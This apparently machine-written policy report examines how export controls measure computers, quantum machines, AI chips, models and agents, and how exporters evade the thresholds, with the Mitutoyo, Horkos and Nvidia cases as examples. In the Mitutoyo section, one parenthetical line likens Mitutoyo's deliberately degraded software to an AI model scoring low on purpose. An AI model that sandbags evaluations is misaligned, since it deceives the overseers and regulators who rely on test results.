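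Officials have also begun to add up the computing power of whole data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a US rule of November 2026 for chips in data centres that serve companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that those companies will get access to more than 12 million TPP, about 2,400 A100s. The total can include several sites if the operator links them to share work. The rule largely closes a gap in CTP and APP, which left out computers on ordinary networks. But as the law firm describes it, the total is a plain sum, without CTP's discount for slow connections.

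### How far is the peak from a measured result?

Linpack is kind to computers because it keeps their arithmetic units busy. HPCG, a newer benchmark, imitates simulations that spend most of their time fetching scattered data from memory. The table gives late-2024 results for two supercomputers, Frontier in the United States and Fugaku in Japan, in petaflops (thousand trillion 64-bit operations a second):

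| Computer | Theoretical peak | Linpack | HPCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 2,056 | 1,353 (66%) | 14.1 (0.7%) |
| Fugaku | 537 | 442 (82%) | 16.0 (3.0%) |

Frontier has almost four times Fugaku's peak performance and three times its Linpack score, yet Fugaku was faster on HPCG. A regulator who used peak performance to limit the kinds of simulations that HPCG imitates would have ranked the two machines in the wrong order.

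AI training achieves a share of peak speed between those of the two benchmarks. In 2021 Nvidia engineers and their colleagues reported running training for a language model with a trillion parameters (adjustable values) on 3,072 A100 chips. Using mostly 16-bit numbers, the system reached 502 petaflops, or 52 per cent of the chips' combined peak of 958 petaflops.

The gap matters because it differs between machines. If every machine reached 52 per cent, lawmakers could set the limit to allow for it. The organisers of a 2002 GOMACTech panel, *Measuring High Performance Computing Hardware and Software Performance*, wrote that memory and connections mattered at least as much as clock speed for predicting how fast programs would run. That is also true of AI chips. When a large language model writes text for one user, the chip spends much of its time reading the model from memory, so a chip with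 a lower TPP and faster memory can generate text faster.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a fair guide to how much training a set of similar chips can do, but it compares unlike chips poorly at other tasks. A benchmark would improve those comparisons, but regulators would have to choose the task, and exporters would have a reason to run the benchmark badly.

### Quantum computers need a measurement

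A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Qubits lose information easily, and a thousand unreliable ones may be less useful than a hundred good ones. Engineers can't calculate the quality of qubits from the design alone, because it depends on manufacturing flaws, stray signals and how well the machine has been tuned.

Entry 4A506 in the November 2025 edition of the EU's Annex I combines the number of qubits with an error rate. Only qubits that are fully controlled, connected and working count. A qubit is fully controlled if the operator can calibrate it, set its starting state, run operations on it and read it out.

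| Qubits | Controlled if the C-NOT error is equal to or below |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

A C-NOT is an operation, or gate, on two qubits that flips one if the other is 1. The annex defines C-NOT error as the average physical gate error for C-NOTs between nearest-neighbour qubits.

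Testers can't measure this error well by running one gate and reading the result, because errors in preparing and reading the qubits would swamp it. The usual solution is randomised benchmarking. The tester runs a random sequence of gates on a pair of qubits, followed by one gate that should undo them all, and checks how often the qubits return to their starting state. Longer sequences succeed less often. The tester fits the success rate to the curve

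A × pᵐ + B

where m is the number of random gates. Errors in preparation and reading affect A and B, so p reflects the gates alone. The tester then repeats the experiment with a C-NOT after every random gate and gets a lower value, q. For two qubits, the estimated C-NOT error is ¾ × (1 − q/p).

If p is 0.985 and q is 0.980, the average error is 0.38 per cent. The limit for a machine with 600 working qubits is 0.4 per cent, so an exporter needs a licence for a machine of that size with that error. The error figure is an estimate, because errors in the C-NOT can partly cancel errors in the random gates or add to them.

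The entry doesn't require this method or any other, and it leaves several more choices open:

- **Which average?** Suppose the errors on five typical pairs are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.5 per cent. The mean is 0.5 and the median 0.3. A machine with 400 qubits is controlled if the tester uses the median, which some makers publish, but not if the tester uses the mean.
- **Alone or together?** Gates often make more errors when neighbouring gates run at the same time. The entry doesn't specify which case to test.
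- **Which gate?** Many machines have no built-in C-NOT and assemble one from another two-qubit gate and some single-qubit gates. The entry doesn't specify whether the extra gates' errors count.
- **When?** Error rates drift, and operators recalibrate often, sometimes daily. The entry sets no time limit between calibration and test.
- **Which qubits work?** The annex judges this by the system's own specifications. A machine with 1,150 working qubits and an error of 0.55 per cent needs a licence, but one with a specification that counts only 1,090 of them, at the same error, does not.

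The last row of the table avoids all these problems, because at 2,000 qubits nobody has to measure an error rate. Below 2,000 qubits, better software can change a machine's legal status by lowering its error rate, though it can't change a chip's TPP. An improved calibration routine might cut the error rate of a 600-qubit machine from 0.45 to 0.35 per cent, and the machine would then need a licence even though its hardware hadn't changed.

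## Who checks the number, and how do exporters stay under the line?

Usually nobody outside the company checks the number. The exporter measures the item or takes the figure from the maker's data sheet, compares it with the control list and decides whether to apply for a licence. If the exporter decides it doesn't need one, officials have no application to review, and a false figure can go unnoticed for years.

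Exporters often rely on someone else's classification. In 2003 Nakano, a Tokyo trading company, sold vacuum pumps to a customer in Taiwan, and in 2007 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found them in North Korean nuclear facilities. According to Toki and Lieggi (2008), Nakano's president claimed the manufacturer had told the company the pumps didn't need a licence. Nakano later admitted it had recognised the pumps might be sent on to North Korea. Prosecutors brought no charges, because they couldn't prove that anyone at the company knew the pumps were for a weapons programme.

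### What officials can check, and when

An exporter who is unsure how an item is classified can ask for a ruling before selling it. In the United States, these requests go to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Officials generally work from the specifications the exporter sends, so a false specification leads to a wrong ruling.

At the border, customs officers see a declaration and perhaps a brochure. If the two disagree, they can hold the shipment and ask the licensing authority for advice. They can hardly repeat the ISO 230-2 test for a machine tool at a port, because it needs a laser interferometer and a steady temperature.

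After the sale, officials can inspect the company's files. EU exporters must keep records for at least five years, and US rules also set five years. EU member states may also let their authorities enter an exporter's premises. Buyers use ISO 230-2 tests too, so a company that understates a machine's precision to customs still has to prove the real precision to its customer, and investigators may find two sets of figures for the same machine.

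### The Mitutoyo case

Mitutoyo, a Japanese company, had about 30 per cent of the world market for precision measuring instruments in the mid-2000s. Its products included coordinate measuring machines, which can check whether the parts of a uranium centrifuge are the right shape. *The Mitutoyo Case*, by Lieggi and Toki, gives the fullest account of what the company did, drawing on court reporting and the Japanese press.

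In 1992 Japan tightened its controls on goods that could help a country make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and many of Mitutoyo's devices now needed licences. The company's profits fell that year. In 1993 officials refused it a licence to send measuring machines to Iran. Mitutoyo's leaders then set up an "export management committee" to find ways around the controls.

The committee developed a program code-named "COCOM", after the Cold War body through which Western states had restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. The program made a machine appear less accurate than it was, so Mitutoyo could declare that the machine needed no licence. Customs officers testing the machine would have got the same poor result. A Mitutoyo subsidiary in another country, such as Germany, supplied the real software, and staff from Japan installed it at the customer's site.

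Today's limit in entry 2B006 shows how this would work. Over a length of 500 millimetres, the entry controls a machine whose maximum permissible error is 2.2 micrometres or less. Suppose a machine has an error of 1.8 micrometres with its proper software and 3.1 with the substitute. An honest tester who followed ISO 10360-2 at the port would get 3.1 and conclude that the machine didn't need a licence. The customer would have a 1.8 micrometre machine a few weeks later. (An AI model that scores low on purpose would create a similar problem.)

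Mitutoyo also sent machines through its subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, which attracted less attention than direct sales to Iran or Libya. Its exports to the Singapore subsidiary rose from 20 or 30 machines a year to about 200 in the mid-1990s. In 2001 two machines went through Singapore to a Malaysian firm that made centrifuge parts for the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan, whose network was selling Libya a nuclear weapons programme. An associate of Khan then sent them to Libya through Dubai.

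IAEA inspectors discovered the trade in late 2003 and early 2004, when they examined Libya's nuclear sites. They found two machines according to Toki and Lieggi's 2008 article, but Toki and Lieggi's earlier report and the police sources quoted by The Japan Times mention one. Police investigators said Mitutoyo used the program again in July 2005 to export three more machines.

Police raided Mitutoyo's head office in February 2006 and arrested four executives that August, including the president. The trade ministry filed a criminal complaint accusing the company of misdescribing two machines it sent to Malaysia in 2001. The company admitted in November that it had broken the law, and the executives pleaded guilty in December.

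The court dealt with only a small part of what investigators alleged:

| Claim | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mitutoyo sent five machines to Malaysia through Singapore without licences between 2001 and 2005 | Prosecutors | Convictions in June 2007 |
| The executives knew their machines might reach nuclear weapons programmes | Prosecutors | The judge agreed |
| Mitutoyo exported about 10,000 sensitive devices from around 1995, most of them illegally | Investigators, quoted in the press | Not part of the court case |
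| Nine machines went to organisations linked to Iran's military between 1984 and 2002 | Tokyo police | Not part of the court case; five of the sales came before the 1992 controls |

The figure of 10,000 often appears without its qualifications. The Japan Times attributed it to investigative sources and specified "most of them illegally", while later accounts describe all 10,000 as unlicensed. The convictions covered five devices and were for exporting without permission, so the court didn't have to decide how often Mitutoyo had used the software.

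All four executives received suspended prison sentences, because they had already left the company and the judge thought they had shown remorse. The court fined Mitutoyo 45 million yen, about 350,000 dollars. Quality Magazine's *Industry News* (2007) reported that the government then banned it from exporting anything from Japan for six months, from 3 July 2007. For another two and a half years, Mitutoyo could export computer-controlled measuring machines and their parts only to clearly identified users and with the proper licences. The combined three years was the longest ban the law allowed, and the ministry had never imposed one that long.

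Lieggi and Toki thought the punishment too light to deter other companies. In June 2007 a government working group recommended stronger penalties, so the ministry proposed fines ten times higher, a maximum prison term of ten years instead of five, and a new offence of falsifying an export application. Parliament had not yet approved the changes in September 2008, but in 2009 it raised the maximum sentence to ten years for exports related to weapons of mass destruction. Officials also did more to advise smaller companies, but neither the advice nor the ministry's proposals required anyone outside a company to test its machines.

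A simpler fraud came to light soon afterwards at Horkos, a machine-tool maker in Hiroshima. King's College London's *Export control violation by Japanese machine tool manufacturer* (2015) gives the ministry's count of about 650 machines exported without licences between 2000 and 2008. Horkos staff labelled them as lower-specification models. One explanation they gave the police was that approval took a long time. A court convicted four people in July 2009 and fined the company 47 million yen, and the ministry stopped its exports for five months. Some of the unlicensed exports took place after the police had raided Mitutoyo, so the publicity from that case evidently didn't deter Horkos.

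### Nvidia's redesigned chips

A company can also get under a limit legally by changing the product. The US rule of October 2022 controlled an AI chip only if it was fast at calculation and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly share results, so the drafters had a reason to include link speed.

Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links, and in 2023 with the H800, a slower-linked version of the H100. Both kept the full calculating speed that AI training uses. Nvidia said buyers couldn't reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit, an important difference from Mitutoyo's machines. Customers received the chip as it left the factory, with an accurate data sheet.

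In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped using link speed and based the control on Total Processing Performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of its numbers, and on TPP per square millimetre. The table uses Nvidia's published figures:

| Chip | Links (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | Controlled under 2022 rule | Controlled under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
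| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H800 was more useful than the drafters of the 2022 rule had hoped. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them, using software designed for the chip's slower links.

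Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rule, and Fortune (2025) described it as the company's latest attempt at a chip that complied with US law. For a data-centre chip with the H20's density, the control begins at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 is 1.3 per cent below that. Its links are as fast as the H100's because the rule no longer counted link speed.

This time the redesign did reduce processing power, leaving the H20 with 85 per cent less TPP than the H100. But Nvidia gave it faster memory, about 4,000 gigabytes a second against the H100's 3,350. Fast memory speeds up text generation, so the H20 was weak for training models but strong for running them.

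In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. Officials had again changed the property they controlled, this time by writing to the company instead of amending the published limits. They granted some licences in August 2025, but Nvidia earned only about 60 million dollars under them.

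### The January 2026 rule

The next change relaxed the policy and added a check that most export controls lack. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, lets officials consider some applications to sell chips to China and Macau case by case, where they previously presumed refusal. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits determine how officials review an application, while 3A090 still determines whether an exporter needs a licence.

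The Bureau gives two examples of chips that qualify. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800. By AMD's published figures, its MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, within half a per cent of the limit, and a memory bandwidth of about 6,000. The drafters seem to have chosen the limits to fit chips already on sale.

The rule's notes require the exporter to count all the bandwidth between the chip and its memory, wherever the memory is, unless the figure for links to other chips already includes it. This leaves makers little room to lower the total through redesign, such as by attaching some of the memory by a different route.

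Applicants also have to explain any change in the model's specifications since its launch. For each model, the total TPP they ship to China and Macau can't exceed half of what they have shipped to US customers. A version made only for China would therefore have an allowance of zero.

The text requires independent testing in the United States. Before export, a laboratory must review every shipment and confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity are "at or below" the figures in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in any party to the sale, and it can't benefit from the sale beyond its fee. The exporter chooses the laboratory and sends its certificate to the Bureau, which can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason. The Bureau also commits to checking applicants' statements itself,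 by whatever method it thinks appropriate.

The rule specifies who does the test in much more detail than how they do it. It cites no standard and sets no operating conditions, but TPP is a theoretical peak, which a laboratory can't measure just by running a program. Suppose an exporter declares a TPP of 15,832 but ships chips with a peak of 25,000. If the laboratory ran an AI training program that reached 52 per cent of the peak, as Nvidia's engineers did on the A100, it would measure 13,000, and the chips would pass because that is "at or below" the declared figure. To detect this, the laboratory would have to establish how many of the chip's calculating units are active, how fast they can run, and whether software could increase either number after delivery.

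The laboratory may test a representative sample that it selects itself, but the rule sets no sample size. If 10 chips in a shipment of 1,000 are of a more powerful type, a random sample of 20 has about an 18 per cent chance of including one. If 100 are, the chance is 88 per cent. The test is therefore much more likely to catch a company that substitutes many chips than one that substitutes a few.

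Accuracy may not be the only reason for the test. The H200 is made in Taiwan, and *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a think-tank memo, explains that sending the chips through an American laboratory lets the government charge a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the country. Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) described the tariff as largely a condition for allowing the sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the chips pass through the United States first.

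### How the testing has worked so far

The laboratories have had few chips to test. The government granted Nvidia a first licence for small amounts of H200s in February 2026. In July the head of the Bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports of the chip to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Limited deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company would ship no more licensed chips of the H200's generation to China (Caixin, *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期*, 2026). China's own import approvals also held back sales, so the low numbers don't show that the test was hard to pass.

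The rule doesn't require anyone to publish the laboratories' results, and without them outsiders can't judge how strict the tests were. Other parts of the process have attracted criticism. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who alleged that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The laboratories also have no influence over who receives the chips they certify, and Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* covers an investigation that found approved buyers with empty offices and ties to sanctioned military suppliers.

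The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on data centres, amends all three parts of the regulations that contain the January terms. Neither its summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions any change to the testing requirement.

The November rule does restrict self-classification in another way. Under an earlier rule, factories that make or package advanced chips must presume that a chip is controlled unless its designer has official approval or the factory can show otherwise. Designers in certain countries, or with parent companies there, now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. At least for these customers, who worry officials most, the factory's check replaces the designer's own classification.

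### Which problems can a better test fix?

These cases involve three different problems: false figures, true figures for the wrong property, and products designed to the limit. A better protocol helps most with false figures. Horkos seems to have mislabelled ordinary machines, so any independent tester who chose a few and measured them would have exposed it. The same tester would have got false readings from Mitutoyo's software, unless the protocol also specified which software the machine had to run.

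The EU's Annex I now covers this for coordinate measuring machines. A note to 2B006 requires exporters to use the error of the most accurate configuration the manufacturer specifies, with every feasible correction applied. So the invented machine above counts as having an error of 1.8 micrometres, whatever software is installed when it ships. But testers can apply the note only if they know what better software exists, and the maker knows that best. Officials could measure the machine again at the customer's site, but they usually make such visits to check on licensed goods, and Mitutoyo had avoided the licences.

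The 2022 chip rule failed because a chip with slow links could still do most of what worried the US government. A better measurement protocol would not have helped, because even the most careful laboratory would have correctly measured the A800's links at 400 gigabytes a second, under the limit. Only the government can fix this, by choosing another property to regulate, and it needs to watch what buyers do with the products that pass. It should do this when a maker gets a product under the limit without giving up much that its customers want.

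Designing to the limit is different, because it can mean the control is working. For training, the H20 was the kind of chip the 2023 rule allowed, and it was much weaker than the H100. A more exact test makes this easier, since engineers know precisely what to aim for. If lawmakers find a product just under the limit too dangerous, the limit is too high or a single number is the wrong tool. They can lower the limit, require a review of products in a band below it, or cap the quantity, as the January rule does.

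Governments can also keep the power to control a product that meets every published limit, as the US government did with the H20. Exporters then have no fixed limit to design around, but they also lose the certainty that makes a numerical limit useful to them. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter when the government imposed a licence requirement, and Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed.

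## What do existing AI thresholds measure?

Chip controls restrict AI models only indirectly, by limiting the hardware available to train them. Since 2023, governments have also set thresholds for the models themselves. Most of these measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

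The best-known threshold is 10²⁶ operations. President Biden used it in an executive order of October 2023 to decide which models developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but American state laws use the same figure, as does a Chinese draft from October 2026.

| Law | Limit | What follows | Operations that count | Training data written by another model |
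|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ | Extra safety duties, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Floating-point | Counts |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | 10²⁶ or more | Export licence for a closed model's weights | Mathematical operations | Unclear |
| California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ | Public safety reports, and a published safety framework from the largest developers | Integer or floating-point | No mention |

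Weights are a model's adjustable parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private, but no exporter had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so in November 2026.

The November regulation limits hardware instead, capping data centres that serve Chinese companies at 12 million TPP. A data centre at that limit, working with 16-bit numbers at 52 per cent of its peak speed, would take about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations and almost ten months to perform 10²⁵. The hardware control therefore affects much smaller training projects than the old limit on weights did.

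### Two ways to count operations

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a standard model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

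Training a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters on 80 trillion tokens would take about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 4 per cent below the limit of 10²⁶.

The developer can also start from the hardware:

operations ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × share of the peak achieved

Suppose the developer used 30,000 chips for 40 days, each with a peak of 2,000 trillion operations a second. If the chips achieved 46 per cent of their peak, the total is about 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which agrees with the first method. But the share of peak performance achieved is hard to measure over a long run with pauses and breakdowns. An engineer who estimated 50 per cent would get 1.04 × 10²⁶, which would put the model over the limit.

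The two methods can also count different work. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, which can increase the arithmetic by as much as a third. The hardware method includes this repeated work, but the simple formula doesn't.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 on general-purpose AI models accept either method. They require developers to record their assumptions and give an estimate that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10²⁴ for a model that took 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's limit. For a lathe with a limit of 0.9 micrometres, a tolerance that wide would make the control almost useless. It matters less for AI models because their compute varies by factors of ten and more, so few of them lie within 30 per cent of the limit.

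### Which computation counts?

The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. Read literally, that includes copying a number, which neither of the Commission's methods counts. The Act leaves out arithmetic on whole numbers, while California's law counts it. This difference has little effect today because developers train almost entirely in floating-point formats, but a developer who moved part of the work to whole numbers would lower the EU figure without training any less.

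Unlike the chip rating TPP, none of these laws adjusts for word length. A chip that works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones reaches 10²⁶ operations in half the time. A developer who trains with shorter numbers can therefore pass the limit with a model that is no more capable than one trained with longer numbers, or use the same hardware to get a better model with a higher operation count.

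The larger disagreements are about the stages of training. Developers usually begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. They then adjust it on selected examples (fine-tuning) and reward it for good answers (reinforcement learning). Many also train the new model on material written by an older one (synthetic data).

Suppose the invented model took 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations in pre-training and 0.3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning, and an older model used 1.0 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic training data for it. California's law counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, for a total of 9.9 × 10²⁵, just under its limit. The recitals of the EU's AI Act also include synthetic data generation, which brings the total to 1.09 × 10²⁶. The AI Diffusion Rule required exporters to count pre-training and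 later training but leave out "the collection and curation" of training data. Its wording doesn't make clear whether generating synthetic data counts as collection.

Developers can also build on someone else's model. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out the original figure for a model above the EU limit, it uses a third of 10²⁵. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the answers of a larger one, and can gain much of the larger model's ability with a small fraction of its training compute. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, included distilled models if the compute for the smaller model cost more than 5 million dollars.

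### A finished model doesn't reveal its compute

A tester with a laser interferometer can measure a lathe's accuracy without knowing how the factory built it. Training compute, however, is part of a model's history, and a tester, customs officer or licensing authority who had only the weights could at best guess it. They would need the developer's logs, and would have to trust that the logs covered every stage of training.

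Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. Many models also perform better when they can use more compute on each answer, and none of the three laws counts the compute that users consume after release.

The EU's legal design allows for such errors. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is only presumed to have the capabilities the law covers, and its developer can argue that it lacks them. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit, using criteria such as its number of parameters, benchmark results and number of business users, and it can change the limit by delegated regulation. Errors are harder to correct under an export control, because an exporter who counts wrongly may already have sent the weights abroad, and nobody can recall them.

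### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Companies may not export a banned technology and need a licence to export a restricted one. The list would apply to moving technology out of China, for example by installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers. It wouldn't apply to foreign users who reach a model over the internet through a programming interface, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported.

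The journalist Rong Zhihui gives the most detailed account of the limits in 荣 (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine Nanfengchuang. A large model's core technology needs a licence if it meets any one of three conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations in training;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a capability that ranks in the world's top ten.

The compute figure matches the American one. The Chinese think tank CCID had translated the US rule by May 2025 and said it hoped the translation would help the authorities (赛迪智库, *人工智能扩散框架*, 2025). That doesn't prove the drafters copied the number, which was already well known from Biden's order. The condition, as Rong reports it, doesn't specify which stages of training count, so the disagreement over synthetic data would arise here too.

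The parameter limit is the easiest of the three to check. Two testers with the same file can get the same count without the developer's records. The main question is which parameters to include. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A model might store 2.4 trillion parameters and use 80 billion at a time. Rong's comparisons appear to use the total, which is sensible because the whole model is exported.

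But the number of parameters is a weaker indicator of ability than compute. A company could also train two models of 1.2 trillion parameters each, one for programming and one for everything else, and use a small program to choose between them. The pair might serve its customers as well as one model of 2.4 trillion. The old computer ratings had the same problem with clusters.

A place in the top ten depends on other companies' products as well as the model's own ability. A model in eleventh place would become restricted if a competitor withdrew one of the ten above it, even though its weights hadn't changed. Rankings also differ because some average many benchmarks and others use people's preferences between pairs of answers. Some list several versions of one model separately, so a single company can take three of the ten places. Rong's account doesn't specify which ranking a company should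 use or on what date. This is less precise than an undated reference to an ISO standard, which at least identifies the standard.

Publication may matter more than any of the three figures. The draft exempts technology that is already public, for example through open-source release. According to Rong, three Chinese models exceed 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. The open versions of the first two face no real restriction, while ERNIE 5.0 is closed and doesn't qualify for the exemption. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the parameter limit but ranks in the top ten. It is also exempt because its developer has published the full weights.

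### The figures for agents

An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, often with other software as tools. Rong reports two sets of limits for agents. Under the first, meeting any one row of this table is enough to require a licence:

| Ability | Conditions | What two testers could do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Planning alone | Chains of at least 20 subtasks, with 80 per cent accuracy in breaking down the task and 90 per cent success on subtasks | Divide the task into larger or smaller steps |
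| Working as a team | At least 60 agents at once, taking no more than twice as long as one agent, with 85 per cent consistency | Give the team one task to share, or 60 tasks |
| Using tools | At least 200 third-party tools, with 90 per cent accuracy in choosing them and 90 per cent success when combining three or more | Use tools that are easy or hard to tell apart |

The second set of limits describes something like military command software. An agent meets it only if it has a decision depth of at least 20 steps or works with at least 10 agents at once, responds to complex, changing situations within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units, and outperforms 90 per cent of humans on a "standard game benchmark". The ban would cover an agent that reaches the draft's performance limits and is mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. For an agent meant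 for these uses, a small difference in a test result could determine whether its export is unrestricted or illegal.

The result of a planning test depends on the kind of choices that ISO 230-2 settles for a lathe. Suppose an agent prepares a company's annual tax return. One tester divides the work into 10 large steps and finds that the agent succeeds at 82 per cent of them. Another divides each step into two equal halves and, if the halves are independent, finds that the agent succeeds at about 90.6 per cent of the smaller steps. If all the steps are independent, the same agent completes the whole return about 14 per cent of the time in both tests. But the second tester has a chain of 20 steps with over 90 per cent success, so the agent needs a licence if the breakdown is accurate enough. The first tester's chain has only 10 steps, so under that test the agent doesn't need one.

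Accuracy in breaking down a task is also hard to measure because a task often has several good plans. A tester has to compare the agent's plan with a reference plan or ask a judge, either a person or another model. Judges can disagree about a plan that is unusual but works.

For a team of agents, the 20-minute limit could apply to one shared task or to separate tasks done in parallel. One agent might take 10 minutes to write a report. Sixty agents sharing one report might take 25 minutes and miss the limit, because they spend most of the time coordinating. If each wrote its own report, they might all finish in 12 minutes and meet it. Consistency could mean that the agents agree with one another or that the team gives the same answer each time it repeats the task.

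Even a well-defined success rate has to be estimated from a sample. Suppose an agent picks the right tool 90 per cent of the time, and two testers each give it 100 tasks of the same kind. Each tester has a 58 per cent chance of seeing 90 or more correct choices, so they would disagree almost half the time about whether the agent reached 90 per cent. A tester who saw 91 correct choices could say only that the true rate probably lies between 84 and 95 per cent. For lathes, ISO fixes the number of readings and the control list tells exporters to ignore uncertainty, so even a lathe right at the threshold gets a definite answer. The figures Rong reports come with neither a number of runs nor a rule on uncertainty.

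A test of an agent measures the model together with its scaffold, the software around the model. Rong expects the agent frameworks of Tencent, Alibaba and other large companies to be the most likely to reach the first set of limits. A framework is mostly scaffold, and a customer can connect it to different models. It might choose tools correctly 94 per cent of the time with a strong model and 81 per cent with a weak one, so an exporter who wants to avoid a licence has a reason to test it with the weak one. This resembles Mitutoyo's use of substitute software, although here the exporter might not be breaking any rule.

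Several limits also apply to settings that can be changed. A developer can cap a framework at 59 simultaneous agents or 199 connected tools, and the buyer may be able to remove the cap by changing a line of code. Response time depends on the computer, so an agent that takes 250 milliseconds on the exporter's chips might take 150 on the customer's.

The game benchmark is the most open to interpretation. Rong writes that programs from NetEase, Tencent and Inspir.ai already beat more than 99 per cent of top human professionals at games such as *StarCraft II* and *Honor of Kings*. But a pocket chess program also beats more than 90 per cent of humans, if "humans" includes people who rarely play. To apply the condition, a tester needs to know the game, its version, the human players and how many matches to run, none of which appear in Rong's account. Rong does make clear that an agent must also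 meet the other conditions of the second set to trigger control.

Chinese industry bodies have begun to write test methods that could supply some of these details. The Shanghai AI Industry Association's *《智能体评测指标与方法》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025), a note explaining a proposed standard for testing agents, says that the lack of evaluation norms has left product quality uneven and the public distrustful. It gives February 2026 as the planned completion date for the standard. A second proposed standard sorts agents into levels of ability. Its explanatory note, *《人工智能 智能体能力分级与评测方法》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2026), argues that testers should use real business situations to check whether an agent reaches its goal and follows the required procedure.

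Both standards are meant for developers and buyers, as ISO 230-2 was. The first measures user experience, partly through subjective ratings, and an agent that is pleasant to use isn't necessarily one whose export a government wants to restrict. Rong doesn't connect either standard with the export limits.

### The ministry's case for clear indicators

On the day it published the draft, the ministry said that most of the proposed technologies have specific technical indicators, which give companies a clear compliance boundary. It also said that officials had consulted research institutes, industry bodies and the main companies, and would remove technologies from the list once they were no longer advanced.

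玉渊谭天's *"中国AI禁令"是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an outlet of the state broadcaster, defended the approach at greater length. It responded to talk in markets and among foreign policy researchers that China was shutting off AI exports. It argued that when rules give numbers, companies don't have to guess what regulators want and officials can concentrate on the real risks. It also argued that independent bodies can assess a model's risks because testing a model costs far less than training it.

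The argument works for the parameter limit. A company with a model of 1.5 trillion parameters knows whether it meets that condition, and no official can decide otherwise. For agents, a numerical threshold without a specified test gives much less certainty than it seems to. The low cost of testing helps only if everyone runs the same test, because tests with different tasks would produce different boundaries.

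Two lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had adopted many of the companies' suggestions and had kept changing the AI entries over several months as the technology developed. Companies now want to know whether clearer operating guidance will follow, which suggests that the annex doesn't explain how to run the tests.

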